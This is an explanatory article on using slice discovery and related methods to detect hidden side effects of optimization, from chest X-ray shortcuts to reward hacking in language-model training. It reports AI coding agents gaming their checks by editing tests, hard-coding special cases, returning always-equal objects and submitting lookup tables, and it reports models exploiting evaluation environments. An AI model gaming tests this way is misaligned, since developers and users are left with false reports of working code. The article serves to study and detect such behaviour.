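# Automated slice discovery as a way to detect hidden side effects of optimization

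## What slices, proxy objectives and hidden side effects are

Slice discovery methods find groups of examples on which a machine-learning model does badly, without anyone having to say in advance which groups to check. Researchers developed them mainly to find the blind spots of image classifiers. They might also reveal the harm a system acquires when its developers train it hard on an imperfect measure of what they want.

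A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, appears on a chest X-ray as air between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is much easier to see on the X-ray than the air. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) audited a neural network for reading chest X-rays on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 films with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

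The radiologist then sorted the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, and those patients were already being treated and mostly out of danger. The network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

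Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain how training produces this. In the training data, collapsed lungs are more common in images with a drain, so a network that minimizes its average error learns a higher starting estimate for any such image. They trained a network on data in which 75% of the collapsed lungs came with a drain. It reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and diagnosis agreed, and 0.23, far worse than guessing, where they disagreed. Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without drains brought both figures to 0.73. So the network had learned about the lung itself, but training on average error had left much of that information unused. This recalibration requires knowing which images contain a drain.

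Larger, more recent models have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large pretrained image models by training a single layer on top of each. The best model caught 96.7% of small lung collapses when the patient had a chest tube, but none did better than chance when there was no tube.

A slice is a subset of examples that share a describable property, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung and no drain. A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of what they want. The X-ray network was optimized for average agreement with the dataset's labels, while a hospital wants it to catch the dangerous cases. A hidden side effect is a harmful change that optimization causes and that does not show up in the proxy objective or the headline metrics. The network's reliance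 on drains is an example, because it improved the training score and the overall AUC of 0.87 still closely matched the published result for this type of network.

### How an average rises while a group loses

Overall performance is the average of performance on each group, weighted by group size. Suppose, with invented figures and the 80/20 split of the drain case, that a network first detects 80% of collapsed lungs with drains and 70% of those without, or 78% overall. After more training, it detects 95% and 50%. The overall figure rises to 86%, even though the untreated patients are much worse off. At this split, a one-point gain on the large group offsets a four-point loss on the small one.

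Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) produced the effect experimentally in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of increasing size to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using a dataset in which few of the blond people are men. As the networks grew, average test error fell, while error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to over 60%. This result depends on the training objective, which gave small groups extra weight. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, larger models do not hurt worst-group performance and sometimes improve it, so size is probably not the cause in general. The gap between average and worst-group performance is more persistent, and the same paper puts it at 40 to 60 points for ordinary training in the 2020 set-up.

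An average can also stay nearly the same while many individual results change. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual test items as an optimizer revises a language model's prompt, and counts the items that go from wrong to right separately from those that go from right to wrong. Accuracy barely changes when the two counts are roughly equal.

### Reward hacking

Developers use proxies because the real goal is often reached too rarely or defined too vaguely to train on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Wins are so rare that a system rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from, so researchers reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters indefinitely.

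Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score in a way that fails the intended goal. Specification gaming is a near-synonym that emphasizes meeting the literal wording of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the marks. Under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, as summarized in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can lower the true reward. By that definition, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

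The fault may lie in the reward or in an environment that leaves a loophole open, and Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, as it is with coding agents. The usual proxy for these agents is whether the program passes its unit tests, which are small checks that compare the program's output with an expected value. An agent with access to the test files can change the expected value. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents exploit tests in ways like this. They altered tests to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing a correct answer of 2 to 3, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. They also told the agents not to change the tests.

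OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks when they came from real software repairs, but only 2.9% when they were short contest problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the exact test or returned an object built to compare as equal to anything. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) cites reports of newer frontier models exploiting previously unknown holes in their own evaluation environments.

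### Reward models and GRPO

Developers train a reward model to score responses on qualities that no unit test can check, such as helpfulness. The reward model learns these scores from human preferences, using pairs of answers to the same question, each labeled with which answer is better. In the usual formulation, it assigns scores r(A) and r(B) so that the probability of A beating B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Sometimes another model replaces the human raters. For the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model judge each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict.

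The standard worry here is verbosity. If raters prefer longer answers because careful answers are often long, the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut, like the chest drain. A language model trained against this reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers. DeepSeek-AI guarded against this bias by keeping the preferred and rejected answers in its data comparable in length. It still ran into reward hacking. In one training run, the score from the helpfulness reward model rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, and for mathematics and code it relied on fixed rules that check the answer.

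Reinforcement learning is the step that turns such scores into changes in the model. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model in training, and its written record is a transcript. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares each rollout with the mean of its group. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically of similar size, to supply that baseline. The result of the comparison is the advantage. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

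$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has 16 rollouts, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, with reward 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If four pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with pass/fail rewards, a passing rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A single pass among 16 rollouts therefore gets √15, or 3.87, the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

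If fifteen honest attempts at a question fail and the sixteenth passes by editing the test, GRPO reinforces the edit as strongly as it can. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the lone success's advantage to 0.94. But as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes clear, it keeps the group mean as the baseline, so a rollout that passes by cheating still gets a higher advantage than an honest failure. When every rollout in the group passes, all the advantages are zero, so once the hack is universal on a question, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

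### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem of slice discovery formally. Each example has an input X (an X-ray), a label Y (collapsed lung or not) and a set of yes-or-no memberships S⁽¹⁾ to S⁽ᵏ⁾, one for each true slice. A model h underperforms on slice j when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0\big]-\epsilon$$

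Here ℓ is a performance score such as accuracy, where higher is better, and ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. For the models they trained themselves, they used a threshold of 10 points of accuracy.

A slice discovery method receives the trained model and a labelled dataset. It does not receive the memberships. It must return slicing functions ψ, each of which takes an input together with its label and outputs 1 for "in the group" or 0 for "out". The method succeeds if, for every true slice u, some slicing function v selects examples that mostly belong to it:

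$$P\big(S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1\big) > \beta$$

for a chosen threshold β. This is a test of precision only, and a lenient one. A function that correctly selects ten patients without drains and leaves two hundred behind still passes.

Slices must have coherence as well as low performance. Coherence is the degree to which a slice's members share one describable property. Without it, the set of all misclassified images would qualify because its accuracy is zero, but that set is no use to a radiologist. The formal statement includes this requirement by assuming that each true slice matches a concept an expert would recognize.

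Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe the steps that most methods follow:

1. Embed each input, that is, turn it into a list of numbers, often the activations of the classifier's own second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce the list to fewer dimensions (some methods skip this).
3. Group the examples that lie close together, usually with a clustering algorithm.
4. Rank the groups by a performance measure, so that a person can inspect the worst.

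Even a crude form of automated slice discovery can work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a basic clustering algorithm on the collapsed-lung images and compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. The same procedure separated almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays.

Olesen and colleagues recovered the drain shortcut on two public datasets with a more careful method, and used it to explain a known gap in pneumothorax performance between male and female patients. When they equalized the share of drains between the sexes, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They also found a previously unreported shortcut. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, the network appeared to rely on the cables of heart monitors. Among patients without the condition, 95% of the images they checked in the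 worst slice showed cables, against 10% in the best. The algorithm supplied only the two sets of images, so the researchers had to look through them, guess that the cables mattered, and then count how many images showed them.

All of this depends on the label Y, which is used to compute the performance score and is also an input to the slicing functions. In the X-ray case the label was good enough to trust, because a missed collapsed lung counts as an error whether or not anyone has thought of drains. When an agent edits a test, no such error is recorded, because the test passes, the reward is 1 and the advantage is positive. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in a language model that games its reward model. The loss falls and the reward curve looks healthy, and the decline goes unnoticed because the human evaluation that would catch it does not run during training.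 *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends computing a separate held-out accuracy as the only defence. That is sound advice, but held-out accuracy is another average, so it can show that something has gone wrong without showing where.

Researchers built slice discovery to find errors judged against a trusted label, but a hidden side effect of optimization is by definition missing from the measure being optimized. The methods can help detect such effects only if a second measurement replaces the label and the groups they then return are real, describable and reasonably complete.

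## Choosing what to measure, so that a side effect can show up

Suppose a coding model in training makes 1,000 attempts at its tasks. In 50 of them it edits the tests, so those attempts pass without doing what the user wanted. Of the other 950, which involve no cheating, 60% pass the tests and do what the user wanted, and the rest do neither.

| Rollouts | Number | Pass the tests | Meet the goal | Pass without meeting the goal |
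| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test edited | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50 (100%) |
| Honest | 950 | 570 (60%) | 570 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| All | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 570 (57%) | 50 (5%) |

The developer sees a pass rate of 62%, but the true rate is 57%. A slice discovery method that takes the test result as its label looks for groups that often fail the tests. Honest rollouts fail 40% of the time and edited ones never do, so the method ranks the edited rollouts last. They do not count as an underperforming slice under Eyuboglu and colleagues' definition, because their pass rate is 40 points higher than that of the rest.

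The same thing happens when developers clean training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an arithmetic puzzle that a model can either solve or cheat on by changing the files that define and check it. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, discarded those that failed the check. Successful cheats passed the check and made up about 1.2% of the remaining solutions. The researchers then trained smaller models on this data, followed by reinforcement learning. At their peak, two of the models cheated on 80–90% of the puzzles.

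Reversing the ranking to look for groups that score too well can reveal cheating, but not when honest success can earn the same score. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organization METR, found cheating by inspecting unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The approach does not work on HCAST, a set of software tasks where many scores are pass/fail and none can exceed 1. In the example above, the edited rollouts have a perfect pass rate, but so would any group of easy tasks. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the proxy.

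### Auditing a sample

The most direct source is a qualified person who checks some of the work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers.

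That adjustment was large, because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. A reviewer this strict, judging the 620 passing rollouts in the example, would reject the 50 hacks and about 182 of the 570 good solutions, so only about a fifth of the rejections would be hacks. Slice discovery can cope with some random noise, but this noise probably isn't random. Many of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, so "verbose code" could easily appear as its own slice.

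Expert time also limits the size of the sample. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of rollouts, the chance that n random audits contain no case of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Frequency of the behaviour | Chance that 100 audits miss it | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.035% | 97% | about 8,500 |

So 100 audits would almost certainly turn up at least one case of the test-editing in the example, but they would probably miss a behaviour fifty times rarer. Finding a slice also takes more than one case. At a rate of 5%, 100 audits yield five cases on average, which may be enough for an attentive reader to spot a pattern but gives a clustering algorithm little to work with.

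Auditing only the rollouts that pass makes hacks easier to find. Hacks are 8.1% of those rollouts, and the chance that 100 audits miss them all falls to about 0.02%. But this excludes failed attempts at cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems with editable test files, and some of the attempts to hard-code answers failed even the tests that the agent could see. Such attempts earn no reward, but they are evidence of what the model is inclined to do.

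The last row of the table is a real case. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and searches the replies for misbehaviour. A form of reward hacking they call calculator hacking turned up in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations after release. A human audit of ordinary size would not find that. OpenAI used model graders and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, which let it set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would still have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

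A large sample also has to come from the right conditions. The simulation had predicted a calculator-hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000, which was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to work with a smaller sample. The method estimates how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to sets up to a thousand times larger than the one tested. The method only works for a behaviour that someone has already named.

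### Scoring disagreement on every rollout

A reference that is easier to run can cover all the rollouts instead of a sample. Each rollout gets a disagreement score, the proxy's result minus the reference's, which a slice discovery method can treat as the error. In the example, disagreement is 100% among the edited rollouts and zero elsewhere, so the hack ranks first instead of last.

For code, the reference can be a second set of tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has two test suites for each of 30 programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden ones combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test runs one query that needs both. Every model tested could score almost perfectly on the visible suite, but the hidden scores differed widely. In the worst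 cases, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent submitted a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs instead of a working compiler.

This takes a lot of work, since the hidden suites average 93 tests per task and the visible ones 59. The gap can also reflect bad programming, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as a pure measure of cheating. An agent whose features work separately but fail together may simply have built the program badly. Gabor and colleagues found errors in both directions when they held back some tests. Honest solutions sometimes failed a hidden test on an edge case, and three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test with a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem.

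They had more success with a judge model, a language model that reads the solution and classifies it. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks. But the data contained only 12 confirmed hacks, and they did not review every solution that the judge passed.

A judge can't reveal a proxy's mistake if it makes the same one, because the two then agree and the disagreement score is zero. This matters most when the proxy is a model, as in the audit of a reward model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies were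 about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Adding more judges of the same kind therefore helps little. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs, but they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases where they agreed and a human had given a clear label. Those cases came from an audit aimed at disagreements, so the figure probably understates the judges' usual accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped much less between frontier models and small open-weight ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so gaining that independence means accepting lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small trusted sample to estimate which errors the judges share, which brings back some of the expense of human audits.

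### Comparing groups of models or tasks

Comparing two models can remove the need for a reference. If an older model attempts the same 1,000 tasks and never edits a test, then "edits the test file" describes 50 of the newer model's rollouts and none of the older model's. This difference appears even if nobody knows in advance that editing tests is wrong, though a person still has to judge it afterwards, as with any exploit found by comparing agent transcripts.

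Reward hacking is often uneven enough across tasks for slice discovery to work. METR found it in 0.7% of runs of OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR knew of only one similar case among the people who had attempted its tasks for comparison.

Judge models also detect reward hacks better when they read transcripts side by side. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave models 517 coding transcripts, about half of them containing hacks. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups, measured by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. The models were also better at naming the type of hack when 90% of the transcripts in a group were free of hacks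 than when 25% were.

That last result points to the main weakness of comparison, which is that a hack common in both groups produces no difference. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated only by overwriting the checking code, and another only by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Comparing these models with each other would expose both tricks, but comparing either with a copy of itself would expose nothing, even though one cheated on 96% of puzzles and the other on 61%.

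Groups also differ for many reasons other than a side effect, and the cause of a real difference can be hard to identify. METR offers three possible explanations for the gap between its task sets. On RE-Bench, the model could see the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

### Comparing early and late checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Running an early and a late checkpoint on the same prompts holds the tasks fixed, so differences in their responses are mostly due to the training between them. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that had seen a few examples of cheating started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, and those that learned to cheat began doing so within 100 steps. A developer comparing checkpoints during training could have caught that change without knowing the correct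 answers to the puzzles.

To compare checkpoints, the developer has to store them and generate new rollouts from each. Training is meant to change behaviour, so the comparison shows intended improvements along with side effects, and someone has to separate them. The comparison also misses any habit the model had before the first checkpoint.

Tracking one summary number over training takes less work but can be insensitive. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes an alarm that goes off when the correlation between proxy and true reward drops by more than 0.5. In the example of 1,000 rollouts, the 50 hacks lower that correlation only from 1 to 0.90, so the alarm would not go off.

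### Polynomaly and the trusted policy

The idea of catching reward hacking by comparing a model with one known to behave well goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Using simulations meant they could also compute the true reward. They then trained policies, the networks that choose the actions, of widely varying sizes.

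With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the policies grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This left the people on the ramp stuck but raised average speed, because more cars were on the highway than waiting. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models would not give enough warning.

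So they proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measure how far its action probabilities are from those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. They then take the mean or range of these distances over the whole run. The scores below are AUCs, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

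| Flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon distance | Mean Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
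| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector performs close to chance on at least one task, and there is no way to know beforehand which one to use. The number of policies is also small. The COVID task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which makes 42 pairs to rank. The range detector ranked 37 of them correctly, and the Jensen–Shannon detector ranked 19. The range detector may do better there because the larger COVID policy differs mainly in when it tightens restrictions, and averaging over 200 days would dilute a few days of sharp difference.

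Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later pointed out in *Correlated Proxies* that comparing actions can miss a harmful difference between policies. In the insulin simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin than a trusted one at every step, so that the two look almost identical action by action, yet over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They argue for comparing the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. They tested both comparisons by training policies with a penalty for differing from a safe policy. In the insulin task, penalizing differences in actions alone did not improve on the safe policy's true reward, while a penalty that included the patient's state improved on it by about a third.

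Later work has complicated the claim that more capable systems hack more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in stronger models, and Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls the evidence mixed, although the hacks have become more sophisticated. Sudden shifts may also give more warning than Pan and colleagues feared. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models trained on a hackable test began to predict the test's verdict, and then to reason about exploits, before they hacked persistently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a detector that looks for outliers in the model's internal activations.

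### What a harm must look like to be found

All of these signals depend on the harm leaving some trace in the data. Pan and colleagues describe a city that measures speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. No analysis of the highway data will find the blocked streets. The same is true of a code change that passes its tests but breaks another team's product a month later, after the log has ended, or a chatbot's advice that hurts someone outside the conversation. Detecting these harms requires collecting data from the people affected, or collecting it for longer, rather than better clustering.

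The harm must also fall unevenly. Suppose the true success rate drops from 62% to 57% because every kind of answer gets slightly worse. Each describable group then scores 57%, and so does everything outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] = 0.57$$

No group does worse than the rest, so there is no slice to discover. A random audit with a good reference could still detect the five-point drop in the average, given enough samples. Comparing checkpoints might also reveal it, because a harm that affects all tasks equally can still vary over time.

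Finally, the numbers that represent each rollout have to separate harmful rollouts from the others. Suppose the 1,000 rollouts cover ten topics, with 100 rollouts and five of the hacks in each. If the representation mostly captures topic, a clustering algorithm returns ten groups that each have a 5% disagreement rate, so none stands out. If it captures whether the agent wrote to the test file, the same algorithm can return one group of 50 with a disagreement rate of 100%.

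## Grouping the examples into slices

Once every example has a score, the next step is to group the examples into slices. Some methods search through properties already recorded for the examples. Others group examples that are close together in an embedding, and a person then has to work out what they share. Newer methods get candidate descriptions from a language model or from the concepts the classifier uses.

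Different grouping methods can give completely different answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 coding rollouts, the 50 that pass by editing the tests have a disagreement score of 1, and the rest have a score of 0. Suppose the log also records the programming language and the type of task, and the 50 cheating rollouts are distributed as follows.

| | Repair | New feature | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
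| Python | 40 of 200 (20%) | 4 of 300 (1.3%) | 44 of 500 (8.8%) |
| Java | 4 of 200 (2%) | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 6 of 500 (1.2%) |
| All | 44 of 400 (11%) | 6 of 600 (1%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

### Searching through recorded attributes

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, a tool for data in table form. It needs the table, a loss for each row and a minimum effect size T, which the user chooses. A slice is a combination of conditions, such as "Python and repair". Slice Finder compares each slice S with its counterpart S′, which is every row outside the slice, by the effect size

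$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mu_S-\mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here μ is the mean loss and σ² is the variance of the individual losses. An effect size of 1 means that the two mean losses differ by one standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A slice with a higher loss can have a smaller effect size, because effect size compares the slice with the rest of the data. Chung and colleagues tried the tool on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Professionals had a higher average loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28). Non-professionals had an average loss of about 0.33, while women averaged only 0.22, so the gap was wider for men.

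The search favours large slices with short descriptions:

1. Compute the effect size of every single condition.
2. Take the conditions that reach T, largest slices first, and report each one whose difference is statistically significant, after a correction for the number of tests.
3. Add one condition to each slice that fell short, skipping any combination that lies inside a slice already on the list.
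4. Repeat until the list is long enough or nothing is left to test.

In the example, the effect size is 0.43 for repairs, 0.35 for Python and 0.64 for Python repairs. With T at 0.4, Slice Finder reports repairs as a slice and never tests Python repairs, because they lie inside it. With T at 0.5, no single condition qualifies, so the search moves on to pairs and reports Python repairs. This small change in T halves the slice and nearly doubles its rate of cheating, though 80% of Python repairs are honest.

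On the census data, the top three slices were married people, husbands and wives, in that order. These are easy to understand but overlap, since the 12,463 husbands and 1,406 wives presumably make up nearly all of the 14,065 married people. Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data into slices that don't overlap, but its second slice was defined by four conditions and contained seven people.

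The loss can be any score. If it is the difference between two models' losses, the search returns slices that got worse from one model to the other, so the same tool could compare an early checkpoint with a late one. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 single conditions, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples.

The more basic limit is that Slice Finder can only use columns that exist. Suppose the log did record whether each rollout changed a test file, and that 80 did, made up of the 50 cheats and 30 honest rollouts that added genuine tests. The search would find that condition in its first round, with 62.5% disagreement and an effect size of 1.83. Easily recorded facts, such as which files an agent changed and which commands it ran, are therefore worth logging before anyone knows which will matter.

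### Clustering the same rollouts

Now suppose nobody logged changes to test files, but each rollout has an embedding. The embedding has two dimensions, which happen to reflect how much the agent worked on test files and how long the transcript is, whereas real embeddings often have hundreds of unnamed dimensions. The rollouts form three tight clumps: 500 short ones at (0, 0), 420 long ones at (0, 1), and the 80 that changed test files at (1, 0.5).

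K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides points into k groups so as to minimize the total squared distance between the points and the centre of their group. With k = 3, it returns the three clumps. With k = 2, it has to merge two of them, and merging clumps of n₁ and n₂ points at a distance d adds

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2$$

to the total. Merging the short and long rollouts would add 228. Merging the test-file clump with the short ones would add 86, and merging it with the long ones adds 84, so k-means does that.

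| Method | Slice returned | Rollouts | Cheats | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute search, T = 0.4 | "Repair" | 400 | 44 | 11% |
| Attribute search, T = 0.5 | "Python and repair" | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| K-means, k = 2 | No description | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| K-means, k = 3 | No description | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |

The attribute search gives a clear name to a group that is mostly honest. K-means with k = 3 isolates a much better group but returns it as an unnamed list, so somebody has to read the transcripts and notice the test files. It also succeeded only because the embedding and the number of clusters were right. K-means doesn't use the scores, so it doesn't search for problem groups. When Chung and colleagues used it on real data, the average effect size of its clusters was around zero.

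### Adding the errors to the clustering

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each example's loss to its embedding as an extra dimension often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the loss. Their method, Domino, builds the errors into the clustering instead.

Domino first embeds each image with a model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text to place both in the same space. It compresses large embeddings to 128 dimensions and fits a mixture model, which assumes that every example comes from one of several hidden slices. Each slice has its own bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Fitting the model means adjusting these to maximize the log-likelihood

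$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S^{(j)}=1)\,P(z_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)\,P(y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}$$

where zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, label and prediction of example i, and P(S⁽ʲ⁾ = 1) is slice j's share of the data. The exponent γ sets the weight on labels and predictions relative to the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the slices do not underperform.

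For the coding rollouts, the test result can serve as the prediction and the reference's verdict as the label. Suppose all 80 rollouts that changed test files pass the tests. If they share one slice, the verdict "goal not met" has a probability of 0.625 and "goal met" has 0.375. Splitting the cheats from the honest rollouts makes the verdict certain in each part, which removes a factor of 0.625 or 0.375, raised to the power γ, from each rollout's likelihood. But each part has a smaller share of the data, which multiplies the likelihood by the same 0.625 or 0.375 once. At γ = 1 the two effects cancel. At γ = 10 the split always raises the likelihood, provided the model has an unused slice.

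The resulting slice contains exactly the 50 cheats and has 100% disagreement. All 50 changed test files, so a reader could easily conclude that every rollout that changes test files cheats, although 30 of the 80 that do are honest. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) give the same warning in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, using pictures of zebras. If a classifier is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people, a method that returns only the errors makes it look 0% accurate on them. The remedy is to write down the shared property, find every example that has it, and recompute the rate.

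Domino fits 25 slices, starting each from a single cell of the confusion matrix (the table of true labels against predictions) so that false alarms and misses tend to stay apart. It then keeps the slices in which the mix of labels differs most from the mix of predictions. Separating the two kinds of error matters because they can cancel out. In a slice of 50 false alarms and 50 misses, the difference would be zero even though every prediction is wrong.

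To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its examples and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, so that a slice of bird pictures does not simply get the description "bird". It then picks the candidate phrase whose text embedding best matches the remainder, so it cannot describe a property that no candidate mentions. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they came from physicians' reports.

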